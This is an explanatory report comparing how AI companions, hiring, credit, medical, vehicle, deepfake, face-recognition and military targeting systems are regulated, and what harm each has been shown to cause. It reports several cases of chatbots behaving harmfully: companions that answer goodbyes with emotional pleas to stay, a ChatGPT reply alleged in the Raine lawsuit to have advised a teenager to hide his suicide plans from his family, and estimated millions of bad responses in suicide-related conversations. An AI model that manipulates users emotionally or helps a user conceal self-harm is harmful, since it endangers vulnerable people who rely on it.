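By July 2026 twelve states, including New York and California, had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. In 2025 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might have amounted to a complete ban for minors, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025).

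The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would impose that kind of ban by prohibiting companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in October 2025. It would also require age verification for chatbots generally and repeated reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Offering a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide would become a crime, with fines of up to $100,000. Congress had not enacted the bill when New York's governor signed her state's law in late October 2026, and LaCasse describes the states as acting in place of the federal government.

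President Trump has tried to discourage state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order exempts child safety laws from the proposed override. This makes companion rules for minors politically safer than most state AI laws, but the exemption would not cover equivalent rules for adults.

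### Europe

The AI Act has no chapter on companions. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell users, both adults and children, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A companion that discloses this would comply with Article 50 even if it claimed to be in love with its user.

Two of the Act's prohibitions could reach further. Article 5 forbids AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They also protect adults, so they are broader than anything in New York's new law.

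They are also much harder to apply. An authority would have to show that a system materially distorted someone's behaviour and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. For manipulation, it must also show that the technique impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. If a companion answers every goodbye with a plea to stay, the company breaks New York law the first time a minor receives one, because the plea is an emotional appeal. A European regulator would need evidence of what the pleas did to users, such as lost sleep or abandoned treatment. An ordinary companion therefore scores 1 in Europe, and only one that crosses the threshold of significant harm scores 4.

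The toughest European action against an AI companion so far rested on data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante objected that Replika had no real age check and gave children unsuitable replies. The order also stopped the service for adults in Italy. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and failing to verify ages. It found that the company's newer age checks were still deficient.

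### China

China has written rules specifically for AI companions. In December 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which simulate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would have made companies remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave a conversation easily. If a user spoke of suicide, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have barred companies from setting out to replace users' social lives or make users dependent.

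Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They prohibit companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and require a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other companion services. Companies must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service or when it grows large, which makes China's approach closer to California's than to New York's in this respect. Chinese regulators also require these services to follow state limits on political content, so the assessment serves purposes other than users' welfare.

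The table scores each law separately, using the strictest demand it makes about how a companion may behave.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force | 2 | 2 |
| New York, S9051B | Signed, due to start in January 2027 | 4 | No duties after the age check |
| California, SB 243 | In force, with the duties towards minors due to end | 2 | 2 |
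| California, SB 1119 | Signed, main duties from July 2027 | 3 | None, unless the company treats everyone as a child |
| GUARD Act | Not enacted | 4 | 1, plus an age check |
| AI Act | In force | 1, or 4 for harmful manipulation | The same |
| China's measures | In force | 4 | 3 |

California's 3 is based on classifying its flat bans on selling children's data and using their chats to target ads as data rules. California's assessments and audits will probably still cost a large company more than New York's list of forbidden features.

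### The privacy cost of checking ages

A law that protects only minors requires adults to show that they are not minors. People discuss illness, sex and debt with chatbots, so a record that links a legal identity to an account is unusually sensitive. New York therefore requires companies to delete this data quickly and to offer an alternative to official identification. Users still have to trust the company, or a contractor it hires, to delete the data.

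California mostly relies on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, so users don't need a separate age check for every chatbot. But the signal is based on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child with an older sibling's phone will pass as an adult. If a company can't get a signal, it must use another method of age assurance or give everyone the child version.

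Any age check will mistake some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 teenagers, and its check is wrong 5% of the time for each group. The service would admit 5,000 teenagers to the adult version and send 45,000 adults to the teenage version, where they would have to provide more evidence of their age or accept the limits. Most of the errors will affect adults on any service where they are the large majority, unless the check is much more accurate for them.

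In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. The decision helps New York defend its ban on sexually explicit output, but it helps less with the rest of the list because minors have a right to hear opinions and compliments.

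### Is a chatbot's flattery protected speech?

Critics argue that the design bans restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, a rule against "personal opinions" looks vulnerable, because an official has to read the replies to decide whether they break the law.

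Supporters reply that these rules govern product design and that a program has no opinions to suppress. A federal judge in Florida gave them some encouragement in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a bereaved mother's lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI. The judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeal court could consider either point. The question remains open, and no court had ruled on New York's law by the end of October 2026, when Bot Mutiny looked for decisions.

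The users' right seems the stronger argument for the companies, since it does not depend on whether software can speak. It applies more strongly to some of the twelve features than to others. A limit on remembering health information regulates data more than expression, and sexual material involving children has no constitutional protection. Opinions and flattery are ordinary conversation, so New York would need a compelling interest and a rule no broader than necessary to restrict them. The first version of the flattery ban would have been easier to defend because it was narrower and tied to the user's safety.

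California's limits on time and notifications apply regardless of what the chatbot writes, which should help them in court. A 2025 appeal court ruling on the state's social media law supports this. The court let most of the law's limits on personalised feeds stand, but blocked a rule against showing children how many "likes" a post had, because that rule depended on content.

Both new laws have severability clauses, so a court could strike down one provision without voiding the rest. A New York court, for example, could strike down the ban on opinions and leave the rules on suicide, secrecy and memory in force.

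## How strictly are other high-stakes uses regulated?

Most other high-stakes uses of AI fall somewhere between AI companions, which are the subject of detailed new statutes, and targeting software, which is the subject of almost none. People use AI to screen job applicants, score borrowers, identify suspects, diagnose illness, drive cars and fake images of real people. In several of these areas, the most important rules are older than the technology.

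### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices.

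The official reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the Act's demands without fixing them.

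For some products, the delay has no fixed end. A company that releases a CV-ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The same regulation banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Makers of these "nudifier" apps had less than five months from the regulation's signing to comply, while makers of hiring software got 16 extra months. The difference is partly practical, since a ban needs fewer technical standards than a duty to test for bias.

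### Hiring

From December 2027, a company that sells software to filter or rank job applicants in the EU must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and register it in a database. The company checks its own compliance, and no outside body inspects the software before release. An employer that uses the software must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the system. National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The European Commission estimates that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026).

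The Act exempts tools that only perform narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting applications into folders. It does not exempt any listed system that profiles people, so a program that ranks candidates on their personal characteristics does not qualify for the exemption.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or software makes the decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it, and rejected applicants can sue. In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal outcomes rather than intent.

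Colorado went further in 2024, passing the country's first broad AI law, but the law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

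The new law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes the main duties. An employer must tell applicants about the software beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain the decision and how the software contributed, and say how to ask for a "meaningful human review". Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

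If a program ranks a Denver applicant 140th out of 200, she can ask a person to review the result, but the new law does not require anyone to check whether the program ranks women lower in general.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

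Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before they use it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that federal agencies have long treated as a warning sign. But the city law only requires employers to publish the ratio, and they can keep using the tool. California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), require larger businesses to assess the risks.

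### Credit

European lenders will face much the same duties as employers. Before using AI to score borrowers, a bank must also assess the likely effects on their fundamental rights and send the results to the authorities, which private employers generally don't have to do. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt.

Data protection law already applies to credit scoring. In 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, which gives borrowers rights against the company that calculates it. The European Commission has proposed changes to data protection law, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that they were still under negotiation.

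In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that refuses someone a loan to give the specific main reasons, so "our model gave you a low score" is not enough. The Act doesn't mention AI, but it restricts its use because a lender can't safely use a model whose refusals it can't explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), other regulators and borrowers can all enforce the Act. Colorado's new law also covers lending, although the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it makes special allowances for creditors and insurers.

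### Medical devices

Since 1976, companies have needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most moderate- and high-risk medical devices. Software that diagnoses or treats disease usually counts as a device. Most companies with AI products use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They can often do this without a clinical trial. Riskier products need stronger evidence. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025.

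The system is built for products that stay the same after approval, but a company may want to retrain its model every few months. In 2022 Congress let companies get advance approval for a plan of specified changes.

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the doctor must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation.

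In the EU, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an inspection organisation that a government has designated. From August 2028, the notified body will also check the software against the AI Act's high-risk requirements as part of the same assessment. The Commission may waive requirements that device law already covers.

### Self-driving cars

A car maker in the EU needs a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. A 2022 regulation sets out how authorities test fully automated driving systems and audit the maker's safety management. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to cars directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

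American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether software can turn left across traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and ordering recalls.

States can require more. In California a company needs a permit from the motor vehicle department to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the utilities regulator to carry paying passengers. Driver-assistance systems need neither, because the person behind the wheel is legally the driver.

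### Sexual and fraudulent deepfakes

If a man runs a colleague's holiday photo through a nudifier app and posts the result on a forum, European and American laws focus on different people.

The AI Act's new ban applies to the company behind the app. It also covers general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The man probably does not break the Act, because its definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity. That leaves national criminal law to cover his conduct. A 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

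Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, the man faces up to two years in prison for publishing the image, or three if it shows a minor. Since May 2026, the forum has had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can penalise it if it doesn't. The Act places no duty on the app's maker, which can keep offering the tool unless another law prohibits it.

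Fraudulent deepfakes face fewer AI-specific rules. If a criminal clones an executive's voice to ask an accountant to transfer money, the AI Act requires a label, which the criminal will leave out. The Act's ban on harmful deception may also apply. American prosecutors would use ordinary fraud law, which carries long sentences regardless of the tool used. A 1991 US statute also forbids many automated calls that use an artificial voice without consent, and regulators confirmed in 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices.

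### Police face recognition

The AI Act bans police from scanning faces in public places in real time, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, police may start scanning before applying for authorisation, but they must apply within 24 hours.

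From December 2027, searches of recorded footage will need authorisation within 48 hours. The rule exempts the initial identification of a suspect based on objective evidence, which probably covers a detective trying to identify someone from a CCTV still.

The US has no federal statute on police face recognition, but more than a dozen states limit its use. Maine prohibits most government use. Colorado requires police to publish a report before adopting a system, to test it, and to have trained people review the matches. Police there also generally need a warrant for live tracking. In 2026, Colorado's legislature considered and shelved three more bills on police access to identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before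 using it, but excludes national security systems.

### Eight uses compared

The table applies the stringency scale, which covers AI-specific law, to sector law as well. Sector law means statutes on one product or activity that apply with or without AI, and its scores are marked "s". Without it, American medical devices would be blank even though the FDA can keep them off the market. A blank means that no rule of either kind was found.

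| Use | Governing text | Trigger | Main duty | Main exemption | Enforcer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting support, EU | AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military use | None | The whole use | None | 0 |
| Targeting support, US | Directive 3000.09 | Software is part of a weapon | Human judgment, testing | Separate analysis tools | The Pentagon | Up to 2 |
| Companions, EU | AI Act | Chatbot talks to people | Disclosure | Obvious cases | National authorities, AI Office | 1, or 4 for harmful manipulation |
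| Companions, US | New York and California laws | Adaptive or social chat | Crisis referral; bans or risk assessment for minors | Many duties lapse for verified adults | Attorneys general; some private suits | Adults 2; minors 3 to 4 from 2027 |
| Hiring, EU | AI Act | Software ranks or filters applicants | Self-assessment, oversight | Narrow procedural tools | National authorities | 3 from December 2027 |
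| Hiring, US | Title VII; state and city laws | Tool affects selection | No discrimination; local review or audit duties | Tools with little influence, under local laws | EEOC, state and city authorities | 2s; 2 in Colorado from January; 3 in New York City and California |
| Credit, EU | AI Act | Software scores borrowers | As for hiring, plus rights assessment | Fraud detection | Mainly financial supervisors | 3 from December 2027 |
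| Credit, US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender decides on an application | Specific reasons, no discrimination | Lighter notices for business loans | CFPB, other regulators, private suits | 2s |
| Police face recognition, EU | AI Act | Search for a face | Ban on live use; authorisation | Three purposes | Courts, national authorities | 4 for live use; 3 for recordings from December 2027 |
| Police face recognition, US | State laws; White House memo | Varies | Varies | Local police in many states | Courts, agencies | Blank to 4 by state; 3 for federal agencies |
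| Medical devices, EU | Medical device regulation | Medical purpose | Outside certification | Lowest-risk class | Notified bodies, national authorities | 3s; 3 from August 2028 |
| Medical devices, US | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Medical purpose | FDA permission | Advice a doctor can check | FDA | 3s |
| Self-driving cars, EU | Vehicle approval regulations | Sale of a vehicle type | Government approval | Direct AI Act duties | National approval authorities | 3s |
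| Self-driving cars, US | Federal vehicle safety law; state permits | Sale or road use | Self-certification, crash reports | Driver assistance, in California | NHTSA, state agencies | 2s; 3 in California |
| Deepfakes, EU | AI Act | Sexual image tool; any deepfake | Ban; label | Personal use | National authorities, AI Office | Sexual 4; fraudulent 1, or 4 for harmful deception |
| Deepfakes, US | Take It Down Act; robocall law | Publication; automated call | Criminal ban, removal; consent | Authorised police and intelligence work | Prosecutors, FTC, communications regulator | Sexual 4; fraudulent blank, or 4s for robocalls |

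Several of these scores are open to dispute. American cars get 2, even though makers certify them before sale, because the certificate doesn't cover how well the software drives. Live police face recognition in Europe gets 4, even though courts can permit it, because it is prohibited by default. Colorado's hiring law gets 2 because human review is a stricter requirement than disclosure, but if reviewers simply confirm the software's output, the law's effect will be closer to that of a 1.

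The table's most debatable choice is to leave out weapons reviews. International law requires many states to review new weapons before use, which could count as sector law and score a 3. The table omits these reviews because the state reviews its own weapon and no outside regulator can stop the purchase. Counting them would raise the score for targeting support in Europe from 0 to 3 wherever a government treats the software as a means of warfare.

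Uses with the same score can also be regulated very differently. A CV-ranking program and a program that reads heart scans both score 3 in Europe, but the company behind the first assesses itself, while the second needs an outside body's approval.

Medical devices and European cars face this kind of check because of laws written for pacemakers and brakes. Those laws were already strict, and they still apply when a product includes AI. Hiring software had no comparable product law, so legislators in the EU and Colorado had to write new rules, which both then postponed or weakened. American car law is the exception among the product laws because it has always relied on self-certification.

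Many of these rules are also less strict when a person stays formally in charge. The FDA exempts some software whose advice a doctor can check, California requires no driverless permit if someone supervises the car, and the Pentagon exempts weapons from senior review if an operator selects the targets. All three exemptions depend on the person having the time and knowledge to disagree with the software, which the duty officer with four minutes per target lacked.

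### One camera, three users

Who uses the system also matters. Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition camera to a supermarket, a city police force and an intelligence agency. Each camera compares 20,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist and wrongly matches one in 10,000, so each buyer gets two false alarms a day.

| User | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | High-risk duties from December 2027; data protection law usually forbids it without explicit consent | Consent required in Illinois; no specific rule in many states |
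| Police | Banned live, except for the three purposes and with authorisation | From a near-total ban in Maine to no specific rule |
| Intelligence agency | Outside the AI Act when used only for national security | Outside the White House memo when part of a national security system |

On AI-specific law alone, the European scores are 3 for the supermarket, 4 for the police and 0 for the agency. General law changes the order, because the police can sometimes get permission for a live face recognition search that a shop could hardly ever run lawfully. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using face recognition to spot people whom courts had barred from its shops.

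The AI Act restricts police more than other users of live scanning, since its ban applies only to law enforcement, but some of its other rules are more lenient for them. Police and border agencies register their high-risk biometric systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see. Two people must normally confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities. The list of high-risk border uses excludes software that verifies travel documents.

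Rules are not strictest where a false match does the most harm. A false match by a supermarket may lead to an embarrassing conversation, while one by the police may lead to an arrest. Someone wrongly matched by an intelligence agency may never find out, and so cannot contest it. Governments can reasonably argue that publishing an agency's methods would help the people it is watching, and that courts and parliamentary committees oversee it in other ways. These reasons support a different kind of check, but they are little evidence that the camera is accurate enough.

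Like the military exclusion, the European exemption for national security depends on what a system is used for. If an agency lends its camera to detectives investigating a burglary, the Act applies to that use.

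## What harm has each use been shown to cause?

Most public counts of harm from AI depend on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to AI and telling a journalist. If an intelligence agency's camera matches the wrong face and nobody finds out, the mistake isn't counted. Fatal crashes are usually reported this way but rejected job applications rarely are, so raw counts are a poor way to compare the harm from different uses.

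### Two databases of AI incidents

Medicine and transport have had official systems for reporting accidents for decades. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that AI has no standard equivalent. Researchers mostly rely on two databases built from news reports.

Editors at a US nonprofit compile the AI Incident Database by grouping news reports into numbered incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, so an entry does not establish that AI caused harm. Richards and her co-authors analysed 962 incidents in March 2025, and by mid-November 2026 the database had reached incident number 1828.

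The second database belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into "incidents", in which AI led to harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. In September 2026 the OECD's *AIM* held about 17,600 entries. The hazards included a speech by China's minister of state security and a UN official's call for regulation, so the total partly measures how much people talk about AI.

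A count also gives every entry the same weight. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Number 1492 is an American missile strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, and number 1493 is two chatbots misidentifying a photograph of the victims' graveyard. The count also depends on what the editor searches for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton, the editor, became interested in fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

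Relying on news reports biases the databases in several ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that growing public interest in AI produces more reports even if the technology is no more dangerous, and that journalists may stop covering a type of failure once it becomes routine. Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

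California's crash records allow a rare check on how well news reports track harm from AI. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage, from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and allowing for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20. Since journalists cover self-driving cars closely, the news is probably an even worse guide to harm from hiring or credit software.

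### The missing denominator

A count becomes a rate only when someone divides it by the number of exposures. For most uses of AI nobody knows that number, which Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. Any count of reports mixes three quantities:

reported harms = exposures × harms per exposure × share of harms reported

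Incident reports rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. Growth in any of the three quantities could explain this increase, and harms per exposure may even have fallen.

Chatbot conversations about suicide show how much a total can differ from a rate. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They scaled this up to all American chatbot users, then applied OpenAI's own ratings of how often its models responded badly.

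| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Bad responses rose by two thirds while the chance of getting one fell by nearly half.

The absolute numbers are probably too high. OpenAI rated its models on deliberately challenging conversations, and the estimate applies those ratings to ordinary ones too. It also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, and a 32% probability that the data are inconclusive.

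The incident databases were little help with this question. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all because of two entries that summarised harm across many users. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

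Even with good records, someone has to choose what counts as an exposure. In an invented example, a hospital links six injuries in a year to its AI tools. That year the tools produced 600,000 outputs, doctors responded to 30,000 recommendations, and 6,000 patients had AI involved in their care. The injury rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 recommendations that doctors responded to, or 1 in 1,000 patients. All three rates are accurate, but a vendor would presumably quote the lowest and a critic the highest.

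### Military targeting

Targeting involves the most deaths of any use covered here, but the public evidence about what the AI contributed is among the weakest. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. HRA, CIVIC and Airwars, three groups that monitor civilian harm, verified at least 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March. Later totals conflict. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* lists 3,636 deaths recorded by HRA by 7 April, of which at least 1,701 (47%) were civilians, and 7,650 deaths counted by the Norwegian group Hengaw, of which 1,030 (13%) were civilians.

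*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign. According to The Decoder, Maven, which has Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists.

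It would still be wrong to attribute all those civilian deaths to AI. AI caused a death only if the person would have lived had the army not used it. To establish that, an investigator would need to know whether the software proposed the target, whether the proposal was mistaken, and whether officers would have chosen the same target anyway. For nearly every strike, the public does not know even the first of these.

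The Minab school is the best-documented exception. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays American media reports, sourced to officials, on the Pentagon's investigation. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some US Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

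In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign mainly blamed human error. The two accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the database and other people trusted software to catch the failure. Without Maven, the site would still have been on file as a military facility, and a tired officer might have approved it as a target. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers using outdated maps mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. But a slower review of the Minab site might also have found the football pitch. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is more definite than the findings the article summarises, which also include staffing cuts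 and flawed intelligence.

The Pentagon could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing its inquiry into the strike. Associated Press (2026) found no final official account more than 120 days after the strike, and the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that "a human made that final call, not Claude". His statement is relevant to Anthropic's contract restrictions but does little to show whether AI contributed to the harm, since a person can make the final decision based on a bad recommendation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a conclusion that doesn't depend on what the AI did.

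In Gaza, Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month of the war. The territory's health ministry had counted over 70,000 deaths by the end of November 2025, without separating civilians from fighters. The main evidence on AI's role comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked a sample and found about 90% of the identifications correct, after which some officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each one.

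If that error rate held across the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the army did not attack everyone on the list, and nobody outside the army has been able to repeat the check. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The officers also said that commanders had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, correct identifications may have led to more civilian deaths than mistaken identifications did, because of the limit commanders had set.

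UN monitors counted more than 2,500 civilians killed in Ukraine in 2025, nearly 600 of them by short-range drones. Operators fly most of these drones by video link. Some models can follow a target on their own in the last part of the flight, but the casualty figures don't show which deaths involved this feature. The OECD monitor nevertheless lists two new Russian drones as an AI incident because AI helps to guide them. Less accurate drones would also have killed people, though possibly different people.

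Public comparisons between software and soldiers are rare. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that members of an American army corps correctly identified a tank in an image 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and under 30% in snow. Those figures are old, and recognising a tank is a different task from noticing that a building has become a school.

Deaths per target would allow a comparison between campaigns. On the first day of Israel's September 2024 escalation in Lebanon, the army announced that it had hit 1,600 targets, and Airwars documented at least 271 civilians likely killed, or about one for every six targets. Researchers could learn about AI from this figure only if they knew which targets software had proposed, and armies do not publish that.

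### AI companions and other chatbots

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers, including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued the maker of Character.AI in Florida, and 16-year-old Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. The parties settled the Florida case and several others in January 2026, without a ruling on whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

The chat logs in these cases survive, which is an advantage over most other evidence of AI harm. The Raine family's complaint quotes ChatGPT as advising Adam not to leave signs of his plans where his family might see them. OpenAI responded that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the logs show that a reply was dangerous, it isn't possible to tell from them what Adam would have done without it.

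About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used chatbots and the chatbots had no effect at all, roughly 14,000 users would still die by suicide annually, and some would have discussed it with a chatbot first. A dozen lawsuits over such deaths therefore cannot show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. But chatbots could also cause a few hundred extra deaths a year without a noticeable change in the national figures.

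OpenAI's 0.15% figure has the same limitation. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the figure implies that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate measures how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, and therefore how much a bad reply could matter, but many of them would have been in crisis anyway.

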